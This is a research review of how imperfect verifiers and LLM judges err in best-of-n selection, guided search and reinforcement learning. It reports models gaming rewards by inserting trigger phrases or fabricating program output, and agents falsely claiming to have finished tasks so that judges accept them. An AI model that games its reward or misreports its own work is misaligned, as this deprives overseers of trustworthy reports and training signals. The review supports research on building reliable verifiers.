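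A judge that compares a solution's answer with its own can favour wrong solutions when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options, the judge always picks a wrong one, and the wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options. The judge then rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges did worse than chance on their hardest logic and reading questions. The effect is much weaker with ten options or with free-form mathematical answers, because two wrong answers then rarely match by chance.

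Precision falls on hard problems even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, because correct traces are rarer there. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct traces and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 92% when 80% of the traces are correct, but only 25% when 10% are. If it also accepted only 60% of correct traces on the hardest problems, precision there would fall from 25% to 18%. In this example, the rarity of correct traces lowers precision much more than the drop in the verifier's acceptance rate does.

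A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems. On hard problems, accuracy soon levelled off. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged solutions almost equally well. These problems were hard for models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models will find many of them easy, so the level at which a better verifier stops helping has probably changed.

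### Judges of computer-use agents

When an AI agent operates a computer, a judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents using websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

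In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Wrong acceptances of any kind outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. If the judges had been equally likely to err on failed and successful runs, the ratio would have been only 1.3 to one, because 57% of runs failed and 43% succeeded.

The table gives results for some of the judges, in percent. The hard set contains 284 runs, and the human labellers had disagreed on most of them.

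| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Hard set: failed runs accepted | Hard set: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2 | 4.3 | 50.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 19.1 | 35.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 9.3 |
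| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 1.2 |

Many verifiers are lenient, but not all. Sun, Cheng and colleagues state that every judge's most common error was accepting unfinished work, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. This is inconsistent with GPT-5.2's rates, which put wrong acceptances of all kinds at less than 30% of its mistakes. Some verifiers in mathematics are also strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

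Agents often declare success when they have failed, and Sun, Cheng and colleagues think judges trust these claims too much. Removing the text record lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7% of them, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Most of the drop in accuracy came from losing the record of actions, as removing only the agent's stated reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The experiment shows judges rely on the text, which is usually informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) addresses such claims more directly, and found that confident claims of completion misled judges on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, whatever the actual outcome.

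Judges can also miss real successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents, describes judges that relied on the final screenshot and ignored evidence from earlier steps. Others rejected a run because the change it made, such as deleting an item from a database, was not visible on the screen.

Training can change a judge's strictness much more than its ability to tell success from failure. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 100,000 judgments on which several strong judges had agreed. On the hard set, the share of failed runs it accepted fell from 86% to 42%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 2% to 34%. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of run therefore rose from 56% to 62%.

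### Verifiers written as programs

When a language model writes a program to do the checking, the balance of errors can reverse, with the program rejecting valid solutions more often than it accepts invalid ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 agent tasks, had them write a verifier for each task, and ran these programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and between 4% and 21% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with programs that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 67.7% and 13.7%.

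The low false-positive rates overstate how well the verifiers work. In an analysis of nine of the models, around nine in ten wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. Such a program never accepts a wrong answer, but it is useless for selection. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a credit-card task with a list of permitted operations, but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution had not used that query, and the program had never accepted a complete valid solution when the model submitted it.

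The newest model whose verification errors were measured in the studies cited here is GPT-6 Astra. None of the studies tests Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as a verifier. The comparisons of generator strength include no models released after 2025, so they do not show how often current verifiers miss current generators' mistakes.

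## What happens when a biased verifier guides the search step by step?

A verifier that only ranks finished solutions can't help when all of them are wrong. In guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions as the generator writes them, so the system can drop a mistake before the generator builds on it. The usual method is *step-level beam search*. The generator writes K candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the b highest-scoring ones. The generator then writes K/b candidate next steps for each of these, and the scoring and selection repeat until all b solutions are finished. With K = 64 and b = 8, each stage drops 56 partial solutions.

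Beam search chooses among partial solutions at every step and permanently discards the ones it rejects, whereas best-of-n chooses once, with every trace still available. If each of ten stages has a 0.95 probability of keeping at least one partial solution from which the generator can still reach the right answer, only about 60% of searches (0.95¹⁰) still have one at the end. Systematic errors would concentrate these losses on certain problems, where running the search again would fail in the same way.

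Hariri and colleagues point out that pruning is safe only if the test behind it is sound, meaning it never rejects a partial solution that could still succeed. A rule that rejects a Sudoku grid with two 5s in one row is sound. Learned reward models generally have no such guarantee.

### When pruning pays

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any wrong step ruins the solution. The table shows the chance of finding a right solution by sampling whole traces and by a search that keeps one partial solution per stage. Sampling eight traces and searching with eight candidates per stage both require generating 80 steps. When at least one candidate is valid, the verifier keeps a valid one 95% of the time.

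| Chance that each step is right | 8 traces | 32 traces | Search, 8 candidates per stage | Search, 32 candidates per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 97% | 60% | 60% |

When completely correct solutions are rare, even an unreliable verifier makes search far better than sampling. But the verifier's errors keep the search at 60% no matter how many candidates it considers, while sampling keeps improving.

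He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, make a mathematical case for search. Known guarantees for best-of-n depend on the generator's probability of writing the entire right answer, which can shrink exponentially with length. Their guarantee for a modified beam search depends mainly on the probability of writing the right next token. This search prunes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. The guarantee also requires the right partial solution to be clearly more probable than any rival of the same length. Without that condition, they construct a case in which a search that keeps one partial solution loses the right one at least three times in four, however many samples it draws, because more sampling doesn't correct a consistently wrong ranking.

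Search can work well in practice. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with a process reward model was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets.

### Coverage at one solution and at 32

Yu, Li and Wang's *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is the most detailed study of how guided search fails. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B (2023) and DeepSeekMath 7B (2024), to generate solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Two kinds of verifier guided the search. A value model, trained on final answers, estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. A process reward model, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, scored the correctness of each step. Yu and colleagues used coverage to compare guided search with repeated sampling.

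Guided search beat repeated sampling when each method finished one solution but fell behind when each finished 32. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution and trailed by about 5 at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the lead of guided search with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, at each MATH difficulty level. For the "unfamiliar" rows, Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data.

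| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
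| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

On level 5, the value model went from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 points behind. This is an awkward result because people most want search to help on hard problems. Part of the trend with difficulty may be a ceiling effect, since both methods probably solve nearly all the easy problems with 32 attempts.

With 32 solutions, the value model's deficit grew by 6.5 and 8.9 points on levels left out of training, while the process reward model's grew by only 2.3 and 1.3. Leaving out a level also removed training examples for the generator, so the verifier may not be responsible for all of the change.

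Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions favours guided search, because it generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it finished. If both methods generated the same amount of text, one guided solution would be compared with about eight sampled traces, and 32 with about 256. However, coverage does not account for the need to choose an answer, which arises with eight traces but not with a single solution.

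Yu and colleagues also kept the number of surviving solutions at eight and generated more candidates per stage. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

### Where the valid solutions went

Yu and colleagues investigated why searches failed by examining every stage of a value-guided search that kept 8 of 64 candidate partial solutions. They had the generator finish each candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted the candidate as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They classed a stage as a generation failure if it had no valid candidates, and as a selection failure if it had valid candidates but kept none of them.

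Selection accounted for 77–89% of the failed searches, depending on the generator and the problems. These failures were most common at stages where few candidates were valid. A separate test looked only at the first step, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems on which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

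The 77–89% figure probably overstates the verifiers' role, because a few continuations are a noisy test of validity. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, and each continuation succeeds 1% of the time. Sixteen continuations per candidate would then mark about 15% of the candidates as valid, or nine or ten of the 64. Any eight candidates would have a 28% chance of including none of the marked ones. The method would then record a failure of selection, although no better choice existed. A wrong step can also count as valid if the generator later repairs it, as happens with Math-Shepherd's training labels.

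### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the verifier's influence. The first draws the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive, and a high temperature setting makes the scores matter less. The second has the generator finish each partial solution once and scores the finished solution with the same verifier. That score either replaces the original one or is averaged with it. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often a stage kept a valid candidate for DeepSeekMath.

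| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Average of original and finished-solution scores | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished-solution score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

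Sampling at temperature 10 kept a valid candidate more often than relying on the value model's scores did, even though it chose almost at random. The value model learned to predict labels of 0 and 1, so most of its scores should lie between them. At temperature 10, a candidate scoring 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0.

The value model could have produced this result even if it judged individual candidates better than chance. Suppose the eight candidates it scores highest are all versions of one idea, so they are either all valid or all invalid, and the idea is valid 60% of the time. The stage then keeps a valid candidate 60% of the time. Eight unrelated candidates that are each valid only 20% of the time would include at least one valid candidate 83% of the time.

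These gains are for single stages, and Yu and colleagues did not report whether either method raised the coverage of a whole search. Choosing at random throughout a search would keep plenty of variety but give the generator no guidance.

### Bias or lost variety?

The same arithmetic makes coverage a doubtful measure of verifier bias. Coverage rises with variety, and beam search reduces variety by design, because its finished solutions often share their early steps. Suppose the generator solves a problem on 20% of attempts. Thirty-two independent traces will almost certainly include a right one, so coverage is close to 100%. Now suppose guidance doubles the success rate to 40%, but all 32 finished solutions share a decisive early step and succeed or fail together. Coverage is then only 40%, about 60 points lower, even though each solution is more likely to be right.

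In Yu and colleagues' experiments, guided search beat a single sample at every level, so on average both verifiers steered the search towards right answers. The deficit at 32 solutions must therefore come partly from overlap between the solutions. Verifier errors still matter, because overlap would do no harm if the search always kept a valid path. But the errors needn't be systematic, and the experiments don't show how much of the deficit would remain if they were random.

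*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* measures both variety, which is one minus the average overlap in wording between solutions, and coverage, which is the percentage of 100 problems with a right solution. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the steps. A second model, trained from the same starting point, predicted the chance of eventual success. Each beam search finished five solutions.

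| Method | MATH, coverage | MATH, variety | OlympiadBench, coverage | OlympiadBench, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 80 | 0.49 | 46 | 0.55 |
| Beam search, step scores | 78 | 0.15 | 43 | 0.18 |
| Beam search, predicted success | 82 | 0.14 | 46 | 0.17 |
| Separate guided solutions | 85 | 0.28 | 52 | 0.44 |

Beam search cut variety by more than two-thirds, but coverage changed by no more than three problems in a hundred. So a search that finishes only a few solutions can lose much of its variety in wording without losing much coverage. Coverage could fall much more at 32 solutions, where the gaps in Yu and colleagues' experiments were widest.

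The method in the last row guides each solution separately. The system samples a next step and accepts it with a probability that depends on both scores. If it rejects five candidates in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. Since the solutions never compete for places, one overrated solution can't push out the others. This method had the highest coverage on both sets, but the differences were a few problems in a hundred, which is weak evidence.

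### A test that doesn't reward variety

Scoring a system only on the answer it submits removes the advantage that coverage gives to varied candidates. It also provides a baseline for detecting bias. A search that chose among its candidates at random would submit a right answer about as often as a single attempt would. If a search does clearly worse than that, its verifier must prefer the worse candidates.

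Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, found such a case. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, kept four partial solutions per stage and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. The best-of-n column averages results over five sample sizes from 8 to 128. A single attempt scored 65.8%.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Search, 4 extensions | Search, 8 extensions | Search, 12 extensions |
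|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human step labels | 76.0 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Conditional reward model | 78.6 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Value model | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The model trained on human step labels raised accuracy by 10 points when it chose among finished solutions, but lowered it by 4 to 6 points when it guided the search. A loss of variety can't explain accuracy lower than that of a single attempt, so this model's judgments of partial solutions were probably biased. Different sampling settings in the two experiments could account for some of the gap.

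For most of the reward models, tripling the number of extensions raised or lowered accuracy by at most about two points. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that more candidates per stage did not help, but it doesn't reproduce the growing deficit in coverage. Only Reasoning State Propagation, Gan and colleagues' own method, improved steadily, by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.4 on Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which introduced the conditional reward model, had also reported that accuracy rose with more samples. It reported the best accuracy at each sample size, which makes the trend look more favourable than a setting fixed in advance would.

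Most of the reward models in the table did better in best-of-n than in search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two methods more broadly, on 23 sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and beam search 71.9%. The difference was not significant, but beam search generated much more text. A search that kept only the top candidate at each stage scored 71.6% when choosing from 6 candidates and 71.2% when choosing from 20.

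Cinquin and colleagues blame the reward model's weaker judgment of early steps. Near the end of a solution, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer, but ten steps earlier the correlation was only 0.37. Even a perfect verifier would show some of this drop, because the generator can still make a mistake after a sound early step.

### Wider beams

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains that a stage keeping w partial solutions loses all the valid ones only if at least w invalid ones score as high as the best valid one. Keeping more partial solutions should therefore protect the valid ones, but each one kept also brings new candidates, which create more chances for a wrong one to get an inflated score.

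Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. At width 4, the search chose among 16 candidates at each stage. It favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that was predictable to the generator that wrote it. The table shows accuracy in percent for three open models from 2024.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
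|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

They explain the contrast by random noise in the scores. In their model, one of n candidates is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has noise with standard deviation σ. The best of the wrong scores then gets a bonus of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives a largest useful number of candidates:

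$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With Δ at 2.33σ, the formula gives a limit of about 16 candidates, the point where the best wrong score typically reaches the right one. Selection is still far from harmful there, because the top-scored candidate is the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. As with best-of-n, equal noise alone can't make selection worse than chance, so the losses for Llama and Mistral suggest a systematic preference for predictable but wrong text.

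Newer and larger models may gain little from wider beams. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam width exceeded 2, and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Varying only the width doesn't show whether scoring errors or some other effect of a wider search caused the declines.

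### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A verifier can judge every step correctly and still guide the search badly, because a correct step may not bring the solution closer to an answer. One example in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* asks how many consecutive terms of a sequence can be prime. The solution needs a short argument about divisibility, but beam search with step scores kept calculating terms of a simpler sequence in the problem, up to the twenty-first. Every published step after the first scored a perfect 1.000.

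The accuracy figures below, in percent, come from the same generator and verifiers as the variety measurements. The step verifier's training data came from MATH, so the other benchmarks were less similar to that data.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
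| Beam search, step scores, top-scored solution | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, step scores, majority vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Beam search, predicted success, top-scored solution | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

Outside mathematics, the top-scored solution from the step-guided search was right less often than a single attempt. Yet a vote among the completed solutions from the same kind of search did about as well as a vote among 25 ordinary samples, so the search had kept plenty of right answers and most of the damage came from picking the top-scored one. Predicted success was a much better guide than step correctness on all five benchmarks.

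Gan and colleagues' results point the same way. Training their model only on step labels gave an average search accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 69.5% for final-answer labels alone and 72.2% for both. Their full method estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains no unresolved mistake:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the new step breaks a sound solution, and $\beta_t$ is the probability that it repairs a faulty one. If the previous estimate was 0.9 and the new step has $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and $\beta_t = 0.3$, the estimate becomes 0.84. Removing the possibility of repair lowered search accuracy by 3.3 points.

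A search could also undo its own choices. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) consider a verifier whose scores lag one step behind. The scores show whether the previous step was a mistake, but not whether the next step is good. Ordinary guided sampling gains nothing from them because it can't undo the previous step. Their method sometimes deletes the latest step and tries another, with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the generator. They prove that this keeps many kinds of verifier error from building up as the text gets longer. The method outperformed simpler sampling methods at writing sequences of matched brackets and Python test cases.

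## What happens when the verifier's choices are used for training?

Best-of-n and guided search leave the generator unchanged, so a verifier's mistake affects only that one answer. Developers also use verifiers to decide what a generator learns. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution during training, the generator becomes more likely to write similar solutions, which are then used in the next round of training.

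In *preference training*, the developer samples several traces for each problem and trains the generator to prefer an accepted trace to a rejected one. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), each trace earns a reward, usually 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. A widely used RLVR method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several traces of the same problem. If trace *i* earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

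$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a majority vote replaces the verifier. Of 32 traces, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 have the right one and 4 have other wrong answers. The 18 each get an advantage of about +0.88, and the others, including the correct ones, each get −1.13. Training then makes that wrong answer more common, so it will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

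### Random errors

If a verifier's errors are random, a correct trace receives an average reward of τ, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one receives *f*, the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so signal strength depends mainly on the difference τ − *f*. For the verifier from earlier sections, with τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

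On a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, selection with that verifier succeeds at most 19% of the time. Training can exceed this limit because each update makes correct traces more common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models verifier errors as random flips of the verdict, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model predicts slower learning when τ − *f* is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on code matched these predictions, although false positives did more harm than false negatives for the same value of τ − *f*.

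Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen 20% of groups. The final score was within one percentage point of the score without reversals, although a loss of nearly three points is within the uncertainty. Performance dropped substantially when they reversed the results in 40% or more of groups.

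### Delay, plateau or collapse

When some property of a trace triggers a verifier's errors, the generator can learn to reproduce that property, which it can't do when the errors are random. Egashira and colleagues tested this difference on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They started with an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time, so they could compare the reward with true accuracy throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two open models from 2025, for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four traces per problem. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 500 further problems.

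| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
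| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did no more damage than random ones, because the models could learn to avoid what triggered rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese before improving at arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues conclude that such errors only delay training. Qwen's results support this better than OLMo's. After training with random rejections, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind, though it might have caught up with more steps.

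Systematic false positives had much larger effects. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all traces then earned the same reward, so learning stalled and accuracy plateaued. With "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy also plateaued.

With "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen's coverage with 16 traces fell from 86% to 4%. The same three patterns appeared in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

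### Why the error rate is a poor guide

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, as scored by the exact checker, of the traces that contain the trigger. It is positive if those traces tend to be better than the rest. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

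| Trigger phrase | Traces containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, but "to the result" appears in ordinary working, while "reason step by" comes from the instructions. OLMo learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common. Correct traces without "let me verify" kept earning rewards, and the phrase never came to dominate the model's outputs.

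A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance to allow errors on only one side of the correct answer, the checker began with fewer false positives but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The outcome also depends on the generator. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other models did not harm it. Auditing the checker on a fixed set of answers could not have predicted this difference.

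Using the exact checker on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then, in most cases, the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

These triggers were artificial, but widely used answer checkers can contain similar rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested four checkers on answers that were off by one. Three rejected them all. The fourth allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted them when the right answer was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, but rejected 9,998 when the right answer was 9,999.

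In 1,287 tests, this checker accepted none of the off-by-one answers below the threshold and all of those at or above it, so the average acceptance rate of 16% is misleading for both groups. A generator that miscounts by one in a large counting problem would earn full reward every time, so more training would not correct the error.

*Where the Verifier Fails* did not train a model with this checker, but Egashira and colleagues tried the same tolerance on their decimal sums. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct plateaued at this tolerance and collapsed at every wider one they tried. Their problems exposed the model to the tolerance constantly, whereas in ordinary mathematics an off-by-one mistake passes only when the answer is a large whole number.

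### Errors in real verifiers

Natural errors can be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B twice on the same 250 Python tasks. One version was rewarded using the original, weak tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the version trained with them was only 0.2 points less accurate on new tasks than the other.

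Nearly half of the rewarded false positives were genuinely wrong programs, but these did not become more common over 400 training steps. This is probably because a wrong program that passes one task's three tests earns a reward only on that task, whereas "python" earned a reward on every problem. Zhang found the same mistakes in the untrained model's output, which suggests that training did not teach the model to look for weak tests. Larger models or longer training could produce different results.

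Judges are more likely to have triggers that win approval on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge approved even with nothing after it. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell from 0.70 to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.87, close to the 0.90 reached with real tests, but Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge.

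A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the training record alone cannot show whether the verifier accepted incorrect traces, because the record would look the same if every accepted trace were correct. The proof assumes that the observer has no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A person who sees "Thought Process:" on every line can use such knowledge to recognise the error, but plausible mistakes are harder to notice. Moya and colleagues propose checking some of the accepted traces for correctness and using the results to adjust training.

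They also describe a feedback loop. When wrong traces make up a larger share of those the verifier accepts, they have more influence on each update, which tends to increase their share further. Learning from correct traces can outweigh this effect if it also makes the wrong ones less likely.

### Late successes

Errors can accumulate in the training data even if the verifier never changes. Preference training needs an accepted trace for each problem, so developers sample more traces when the first few fail. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the solutions found this way are less trustworthy because, as with the HumanEval programs, those that pass only after many attempts come mostly from hard problems.

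Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect can be. Take the verifier with τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 and the earlier mix of problems, half solved 50% of the time and half 5%. A trace passes with probability 0.55 on an easy problem and 0.235 on a hard one. If the first pass comes on attempt *k*, then

$$P(\text{hard}\mid k) = \frac{0.235 \times 0.765^{\,k-1}}{0.235 \times 0.765^{\,k-1} + 0.55 \times 0.45^{\,k-1}}.$$

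An accepted trace is wrong 18% of the time on easy problems and 81% on hard ones. The last column is the average of these figures, weighted by the chance of each kind of problem.

| First accepted attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the accepted trace is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 42% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 61% |
| 8 | 95% | 77% |

The number of attempts matters only because it suggests how hard the problem is. If the developer already knew how often the generator solves the problem, an answer that passed the verifier after many attempts would be no more suspicious than one that passed early.

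Rao and colleagues prove that the risk always rises with the number of attempts if every level of generator accuracy is equally likely beforehand, the verifier accepts all correct traces, and its false-positive rate is the same on every problem. If that rate varies, a run of rejections may also mean that the verifier rarely accepts wrong traces on that problem, which makes a late pass more trustworthy.

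To measure the effect, researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and used an automatic checker to compare each final answer with a reference. Mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, based on how many attempts it took to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. They rejected 28% when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The increase from the first group to the last is too large to be chance. The mathematicians also rejected right answers with unsound reasoning, and these probably account for most of the rejections because the checker had already accepted the final answers.

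Training with more false positives can still produce a better model. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. With 16 samples per problem, the generator matched a corrupted answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples. But the 16-sample version was more accurate after training, at 19.1% against 12.7%, perhaps because the larger samples supplied many more usable training pairs.

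### Errors that share a group

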